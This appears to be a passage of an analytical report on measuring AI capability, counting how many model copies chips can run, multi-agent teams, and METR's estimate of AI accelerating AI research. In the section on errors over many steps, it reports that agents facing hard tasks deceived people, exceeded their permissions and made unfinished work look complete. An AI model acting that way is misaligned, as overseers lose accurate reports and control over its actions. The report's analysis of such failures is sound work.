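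A high rate of guessing doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers overall. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the others, giving 50 wrong answers. A second model that answers 500 correctly and guesses wrong on 11 percent of the others gives 55. The first model answers far more questions correctly, but when it can't, its user gets a warning only half the time.

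Tests that cover more professions tend to produce lower scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that covers eleven fields, including biology, chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But without scores from lawyers and biologists on the same questions, we can't tell how far models fall short of an expert.

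### Results from real work

Developers have improved their models fastest where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded, needs a clear signal of success. A computer can test a program or check a proof, but a choice of research direction may take months to judge. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other skills might not have sped up as much. Most benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check, so they tend to test the kind of work that suits models best.

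Evaluators can correct for this by using tasks from actual jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own staff use AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46 percent of the time in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 percent, up from 13 percent. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with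 rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Comparing horizons at 80 percent reliability, he finds that METR's trend implies 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

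Naam's ratio is probably too large. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI progress. METR did measure a figure of 27 hours, but for 50 percent reliability, a much easier standard. OpenAI's success rates suggest a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours on its internal work, which would make the gap at that standard about thirteenfold.

A thirteenfold gap is still serious, and OpenAI's results hint at its cause. When the tasks doubled in length, success fell only from 46 to 35 percent, so agents must have failed many of the shorter tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the unwritten things employees learn on the job, such as which colleague's results to distrust or why the team abandoned an obvious approach last year. Some requests may have been unclear or impossible, in which case a human would have failed too. METR's human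 testers have no inside knowledge either, so its tests can't measure how much lacking it hurts models' performance.

The sceptics are therefore right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't give an employer 27 hours of dependable work. But the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so AI systems are getting better at real work too.

### Errors over many steps

Even a very high success rate on each step can be too low for a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. With 500 steps, it is below 1 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the model completes the 100-step project 90 percent of the time and the 500-step project 61 percent of the time. Yet the difference between error rates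 of 1 percent and 0.1 percent is hard to notice in a short test.

Checking the model's work can achieve the same improvement without a better model. Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 90 percent of mistakes and never rejects correct work, and the model repeats any step that fails. About one mistake per thousand steps then goes undetected, so the model completes the 100-step project about 90 percent of the time. It repeats only about one step in a hundred. If the checker catches only half of the mistakes, the chance of success is about 60 percent.

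This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but GPT-5's results show why that can be wrong. Suppose an owner lets a model try a whole task five times and has a test that always identifies the best result. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time. If instead the model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at another third and has an even chance on the rest, five attempts raise the success rate from 50 percent to only about 66 percent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67 percent. The owner needs a different model, a new approach or a person for the tasks the model always fails.

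The checker can also miss the same errors as the model, especially if it is another copy of that model. Some errors are also deliberate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish. A checker that catches 90 percent of accidental errors might still miss most cases where an agent has made unfinished work look complete.

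All this widens the gap between kinds of work on long projects. Copies of an AI programmer can run thousands of tests after every change and undo whatever fails. A copy that chooses a poor research question may get no sign of it for months, and all the work it does in that time is wasted, however well done. METR saw a small version of this in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

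### From a score to a profile

On the evidence above, public models in late 2026 do not yet match skilled professionals on most cognitive tasks in most fields. That overall judgment leaves out the fields in which they already do, which a profile with a separate rating for each kind of work would show.

| Kind of work | Best public models, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coding and optimisation with automatic scoring | Expert level, compared with professionals new to the project |
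| Self-contained software projects of about three working days | Near expert level where a good test can reject the failures; too unreliable without one |
| Everyday work of a research organisation | Below the standard of an employee, and very uneven between tasks |
| Designing evaluations and weighing arguments | Below expert level or borderline, but improving |
| Recognising gaps in their own knowledge | From good to poor, depending on the model |

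Each entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, so "expert level at programming" is too vague. A usable entry would state that a named model, with named tools and up to five attempts, completed 80 percent of a set of eight-hour programming tasks, that professionals new to the code completed 85 percent, and that a program scored both. It should then list what the test left out, such as work on a large existing system or with colleagues who change their minds. Where there is no evidence for a field such as chemistry, the entry should be blank, even if the model has a strong result in mathematics.

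The analyst can then compare the profile with the danger being assessed. The danger from Mitre's million programmers depends only on the software entries. Anthropic's staff route would also need a high entry for choosing research ideas. Planning against a live opponent needs a separate entry, because METR found in early 2026 that agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at building software.

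Every entry also needs a date. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon measured six months ago is about a third as long as that of today's best models, and developers may already be using stronger, unreleased models.

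## Estimating how much work many copies can do

Once analysts know what one copy of a model can do, they must estimate how many copies its owner can run and how much useful work those copies would finish. The number of copies can mostly be calculated from the owner's chips, but the amount of work they would do is far less certain. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of OpenAI's chips in 2025 was equivalent to about 7 million human workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

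### From chips to copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. Every token takes a certain number of operations (single multiplications or additions), so:

copies = (computing speed × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Computing speed is the number of chips times the theoretical maximum number of operations each can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The number of operations per token is about twice the number of parameters the model uses for each token, because each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition.

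Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they can do 10²⁰ operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁹ at 30 percent utilisation. A model that needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token then produces 75 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the data centre can run 7.5 million copies at once.

Real figures can move this result a long way. The table changes one input at a time.

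| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.5 million |
| Half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 | 129 million |
| Utilisation of 5 percent | 1.25 million |
| A smaller model (6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token) | 47 million |
| A larger model (6 × 10¹¹ operations per token) | 5 million |
| 35 tokens per second per copy | 2.1 million |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and that about half of its computing power that year went to inference. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The low utilisation figure is 5 percent, the bottom of the 5 to 30 percent range that Epoch AI assumes.

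The smaller model is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The larger model's size is set at the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5, because OpenAI hasn't published the actual figure. Outsiders have to guess the size of most frontier models.

The last row uses a speed that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats as the minimum users will accept. In this formula, making each copy faster reduces the number of copies, because total output stays at 75 million tokens a second.

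### Memory and long contexts

The formula counts only arithmetic, but chips must also fetch data from memory. To produce a token, they must read the model's parameters, which for Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read them in just under a millisecond. If the rack served only one copy, its arithmetic circuits would be idle for most of that time, so operators use each read to serve hundreds of copies.

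Each copy also has its own context, the text it has read and written so far. The chips store intermediate results for that text and reread them for every new token. At 8,500 tokens of context, these results take up about 280 megabytes per copy, and their size grows in proportion to the context's length. A longer context also requires more arithmetic per token.

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, is a real counterpart to the illustrative one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that it was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips by December 2025. Each chip can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second at 4-bit precision. With 30 percent utilisation and 10 tokens a second per copy, the formula gives 470 million copies of Kimi K2.6.

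Epoch AI's own estimate, fitted to real tests, is about 400,000 tokens a second per rack for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that rate, Abilene could run about 56 million copies. Most of the difference comes from the model having to process eight tokens of input for every token it writes. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch's estimate for all the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips falls from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. The same fortyfold drop would reduce Abilene's copies to 1.4 million.

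Agents working on large software projects often have contexts that long, so the lowest figure may be the most relevant to expert work. That figure could also be too low, because Epoch treats every request as new, but an operator can reuse stored results when an agent returns to the same text.

### From tokens to expert-hours

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

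The two methods give very different answers. Working around the clock, the 7.5 million copies in the example write about 6.5 trillion tokens a day. That output equals 27 million workers when compared with the speed of human thought, but only 0.8 to 8 million when compared with the tokens models use to finish METR's tasks. The second method is a better guide to expert work because it counts all the tokens spent on finished tasks, including the thousands a model writes during extended reasoning before it answers. If a new model reasons for twice as long on each task, the same chips do half as many tasks.

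A copy can therefore generate tokens faster than a person thinks and still take longer to finish a task. In May 2026, leading models generated about 30 to 60 tokens a second, roughly four to seven times the human thinking speed that Epoch assumes. But at 40 tokens a second, a task that takes a person an hour would take a copy 42 minutes if it needed 100,000 tokens, and almost seven hours if it needed a million.

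A rougher conversion gives a similar total. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour. At that rate, the 480,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch assumed OpenAI had for inference could do the work of about 2.9 million people. Both estimates cover only tasks that models can already do, so neither means that OpenAI could replace millions of employees.

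### Amodei's numbers and independent estimates

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. The comparison below converts his numbers and other estimates into people working eight-hour days. It assumes that copies never stop and that a copy at ten times human speed does ten times the work.

| Estimate | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
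| Amodei's definition, with two million copies at 10 times human speed | 60 million |
| AI 2027, one million copies at 50 times human speed | 150 million |
| Amodei's thought experiment, 50 million copies at 10 times human speed | 1.5 billion |

The low end of Amodei's definition looks attainable. Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that rate for two years, 7 million workers would become about 80 million. The country of 50 million geniuses would need almost twenty times more capacity, and the models would also have to be geniuses. More efficient algorithms could supply some of that capacity, but models that think longer about harder problems would use some of it up.

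AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is closer to Amodei's estimate. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies on just 6 percent of its computing power. Using all of its computing power, the company could run nearly 17 million, which at 50 times human speed would exceed the output of Amodei's "country of geniuses". The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027. It also equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which would be nearly 80 times human speed by Epoch's measure. Analysts should therefore convert such claims into tokens before comparing them.

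### Cost and supervision

The price of tokens determines whether anyone would pay for this work. The table applies GPT-5's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per expert-hour to several models. The newer models may need more or fewer tokens, and the figures leave out the cost of input tokens.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost per expert-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | $4 | $0.40 to $4 |
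| GPT-5 | $10 | $1 to $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $3 to $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $5 to $50 |

The price for GPT-6 Astra is based on Willison's (2026) calculation, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer costs $50 to $100 an hour, so every model in the table looks cheaper.

Failed attempts and checking can make an agent more expensive than an engineer. Suppose a task takes an engineer six hours at $75 an hour, or $450. At GPT-6 Astra's price, one attempt by an agent costs $30 to $300. If 35 percent of attempts succeed, as OpenAI reported for internal tasks of four to eight hours, and each attempt has the same chance, the average success costs $86 to $857 in tokens. If an engineer spends half an hour checking each attempt, that adds $107 per success, which is more than the tokens cost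 at the low end. The total is $193 to $964, so the agent may cost less than half as much as the engineer or more than twice as much.

Supervision also limits the total amount of work, however cheap the copies are. The investor Tunguz notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed human intervention. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each spend four hours a day helping agents, and each task needs 15 minutes of help, they can support 16,000 tasks a day. If each task replaces six hours of expert work, the agents do the work of 12,000 people. Adding chips to run millions more agents would not increase that output.

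OpenAI's results are consistent with such a limit. Tunguz reports that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute produced three times the work-hours. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But the experiments also need chips, so the small increase doesn't prove that the agents' work was worth little.

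### The discount for parallel work

A million copies that need no supervision still don't produce a million times the output of one. If two research teams make the same discovery, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

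Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the size of this limit. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, *N* copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of:

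1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If 1 percent of a project's work must be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish it 91 times as fast as one copy. A million copies finish it just under 100 times as fast, so the additional 999,000 add little speed.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the simple case, *N* copies each estimate the same quantity and someone averages the results. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as accurate as one from *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent copies. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million copies is no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones.

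*ρ* has to be measured. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes running a small pilot to find out how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and whether adding agents would contribute more. If it would not, the team's owner could mix different models or train copies differently. Trammell expects AI teams eventually to become more varied than human ones. He also thinks they may be much easier to coordinate, since a new copy can start with all the information the other copies have.

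These discounts apply to copies that work on the same problem. The discount is very small for a million copies that each review an unrelated contract. Analysts should therefore choose the discount by the type of job, using a small one for searching many separate programs for flaws and a large one for designing a single missile.

### Evidence from teams of agents

Most experiments with small teams have found that extra agents soon stop helping. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of team size. On logic problems, eight agents did much worse than one. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased a team from 10 agents to 20, most models finished more tasks in total, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent and that of OpenAI's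 o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 percent. *Silo-Bench* (2026) found that the models it tested mostly could not coordinate teams of 50 to 100 agents.

Adding agents may help less when a single agent already does a task well. *PACE* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. When a single agent already got more than about 45 percent of a task right, adding agents that communicated made the results worse. *PACE* warns that 45 percent may not be a real threshold, because scores near the maximum have less room to rise and the tasks with high and low scores came from different tests. The study also found that teams improved results on financial analysis, which divides easily, and worsened them on step-by-step software planning. This finding is easier to trust because it fits Amdahl's law.

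Much larger teams have since succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a computer can check every step. A researcher and dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using a platform built for such projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later did the same job without the platform or the researcher. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens.

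One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. A grader checked each submitted proof, so a bad one couldn't spoil the rest of the work. Organisation clearly mattered, because early attempts in the September project had failed when agents lost track of each other's work. But the ninefold gain in speed can't be credited to the extra agents alone, because the second team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project.

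OpenAI's result was more impressive because nobody had published a proof to follow. Its 10,000 agents showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, settling one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a formal check in the programming language Lean confirmed the proof. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took 88 hours and used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. On average, each agent sent a message about every 20 minutes and produced about 48,000 tokens of output per message. The agents mostly worked and seldom communicated, which may be how they avoided the small teams' soaring communication overhead.

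If all 10,000 copies worked throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or 410,000 together. One GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many on short requests. OpenAI's unreleased model is probably larger and its contexts longer, but even a hundred racks would contain chips equal to 7 percent of Abilene's in December 2025. A state or company could therefore get results of this kind without a country of geniuses.

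Naam argues that more agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large team can solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't refute him, since OpenAI hasn't reported how a hundred agents using the same model would have done. OpenAI also had a valuable hint, because it started after hearing a rumour that others had solved the problem. Trammell proposes an experiment that would help settle the question, in which teams of increasing size get the same research problem and the same amount of time, to see at what size extra agents stop contributing.

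### Two national measures

Governments have little idea how much of this work their countries could do in an emergency. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is online.

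National Inference Compute would be more useful to a government than a count of chips, because it accounts for memory, software and the quality of the available models. To compare two countries, analysts have to hold model quality and context length constant. Otherwise the fortyfold difference between short and long requests could hide any real gap between the countries. They must also decide whether to count chips inside a country's borders or chips its companies own, including those abroad. The measure is in tokens, so the government would still have to convert it into expert-hours and apply the discounts for supervision and parallel work.

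*Expert-Level AI at Scale* proposes the latency measure because a country may have plenty of computing power that it can't use in a crisis. Suppose country A can produce a billion tokens a second but needs 90 days to redirect its chips to government work, while country B can produce 200 million and needs five days. Country A's larger capacity wouldn't help it in a one-month crisis, and country B would have done more work in total until day 111.

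Latency depends mostly on diverting existing chips, because new data centres take too long to build for most emergencies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that construction takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. A government might need to deal with only a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But those chips already have users, and demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A mobilisation would take capacity away from businesses and perhaps hospitals.

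A government could measure its latency with an exercise. It would ask the cloud companies to free a stated number of chips, load an approved model onto them and connect it to the agencies that need it. The government would then time how long they took to complete a realistic job.

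## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have the best models before anyone else, many chips to run them on, and work that suits the models' strengths. If running many copies of a model speeds up any field, AI research will probably be among the first. Unlike new drugs, the better models that come from faster research can also do the next round of research.

Some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of AI progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Better hacking tools, weapon designs and laboratory methods might then all arrive before governments had prepared for any of them. Anthropic's threshold covers several fields, but the company evaluates AI research first for this reason.

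Analysts need to distinguish the pace multiplier, which indicates how much sooner dangerous abilities may arrive, from the labour uplift, which measures how much AI helps the people who build it. A labour uplift of ten can accompany a pace multiplier of only two, so a researcher's sense of being ten times as productive is consistent with an index showing that progress has only doubled in speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

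The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

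METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to measure progress across several generations of models. A single benchmark can't cover that range, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. AECI combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

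In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
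| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment also drew on interviews and unpublished data, and most but not all of the team agreed with it.

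METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, and a company recovering from a slow period can look as if it has permanently sped up.

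The newer, unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with ordinary progress before and after it, rather than part of a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), concedes that one could argue this from public models alone. The unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

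### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that other causes unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

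The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

Epoch AI has found a different cause for faster progress across the industry. In its data from 2023 onward, progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without extended reasoning. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes both kinds of model. Some of the later acceleration could therefore come from comparing a period of only reasoning models with a mixed one. However, a one-off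 jump during the baseline would have the opposite effect, because it would make the earlier pace look faster.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgment. The public figures are good evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, but much weaker evidence that the multiplier is two rather than 1.4. Even 1.4 is higher than the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt's forecast for this year was a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

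### Converting pace into labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In Anthropic's illustrative year, training compute and algorithms each improve threefold. If compute grows no faster than this, algorithms have to improve at three times their usual pace for overall progress to double.

Better algorithms depend on chips for experiments as well as on researchers' time. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. If labour and experiment compute matter equally:

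algorithmic pace = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Tripling the algorithmic pace with no extra experiment compute then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Under these assumptions, a pace multiplier of *m* requires (2*m* − 1)² times the labour.

| Pace multiplier | Speedup in algorithms | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

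Small differences in the estimated pace of progress imply large differences in labour uplift. METR would not have been surprised by a pace multiplier of 1.3 or of 3, and the uplifts these imply differ almost tenfold. The required uplift also depends on the two weights. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress rather than half, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 6. If instead labour has a weight of 0.55 in the research formula, as Greenblatt has suggested, it requires about 7.

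In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a labour uplift of about ten. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She calculates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, then squares it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

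Cotra then raises the estimate because ideas get harder to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that each threefold improvement in algorithms makes the next one take 50 percent more labour, and that a company normally has a year to hire the extra people. If it triples its pace, it goes through three such steps in a year and needs 3.4 times the labour, but hiring still supplies only 1.5 times. AI has to make up the difference, so an uplift of 9 at the start of the year must reach about 20 by the end to keep the pace steady. Because Anthropic had been moving faster for several months by October, Cotra settles on an uplift of roughly ten, with a wide margin either way.

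An uplift of ten speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because adding people who work in parallel brings diminishing returns. Cotra compares such an uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives ten days for each day outside. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Her estimate depends on METR's, so it isn't separate evidence that the pace has doubled. She notes that it is close to the twelvefold speedup reported by Anthropic's staff, but this would be stronger support if the staff figure were a careful measurement.

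### Why faster coding overstates faster research

Other analysts start from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day (that is, added it to the company's shared code) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, used the Cobb-Douglas formula to convert this into an uplift in the researchers' total output. The uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8, if they used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else.

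Kwa shows that the uplift hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and discussing results. If code is a poor substitute for that work, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in output means that each hour of coding has become about 23 times as productive, and the uplift is about 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent most of their time on it, so each hour need be only about five times as productive, and the uplift is about 2.9. It is partly luck that the differences in coding time and hourly productivity nearly cancel when output has risen about eightfold.

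Kwa's method treats a new line of code as worth as much as an old one, but he gives several reasons to doubt this. AI may help more with low-stakes code than with code that matters, which would reduce the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code can also be wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task, though the margin of error was wide. Adjusting for both, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

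People also write code that they would never have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one check. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary, and half of what was left after removing the excess were nearly worthless, eight times the code would be 2.7 times the useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Employees may also produce more code because managers can easily count it, and some of the code may go into products instead of research.

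Kwa still thinks that the uplift from coding agents was probably above 2 and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so the wordiness of AI code is unlikely to explain much of the later growth. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

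Kwa's figure looks far lower than Cotra's mostly because of two differences. Kwa wrote in July about code from the spring, while Cotra wrote about October. Kwa also estimates that it would take an uplift of about 3.5 to double the overall pace, because his formula covers research alone and leaves out training compute, which AI labour doesn't speed up. When training compute is included, his uplift of 2.5 implies a pace multiplier of about 1.3. That fits Anthropic's April assessment, which put AI's effect on its progress "well short of" a doubling and found the gains more in engineering than in research judgment.

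Later code figures are larger but less useful. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa used a different baseline, but his formula would give an uplift of 6.7. However, the result now depends heavily on how well code substitutes for other work. The uplift is 3.7 if code is a poor substitute and 12 if it is a good one. The first case requires each hour of coding to be about 550 times as productive as before, and the second requires researchers to spend 96 percent of their time on code. Both are hard to believe, so much of the new code is probably worth less than the old.

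### Staff surveys and work led by Claude

Employees can consider things that a count of code leaves out, but they are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, and their tools were much worse.

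Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) found that developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial that loses the tasks on which AI helps most will underestimate the benefit, and the developers' reluctance is some evidence that the benefit has grown.

Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March 2026. In October, according to Brinsa, they reported an average of about 12 with the company's most capable internal model, in informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. The rise from 4 to 12 may be more informative than either number, since some of the same people were probably overconfident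 both times, but it compares a survey with a poll.

A model's time horizon is not enough on its own to work out how much the model speeds up research. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate a speedup from a time horizon, evaluators would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and writing code by hand.

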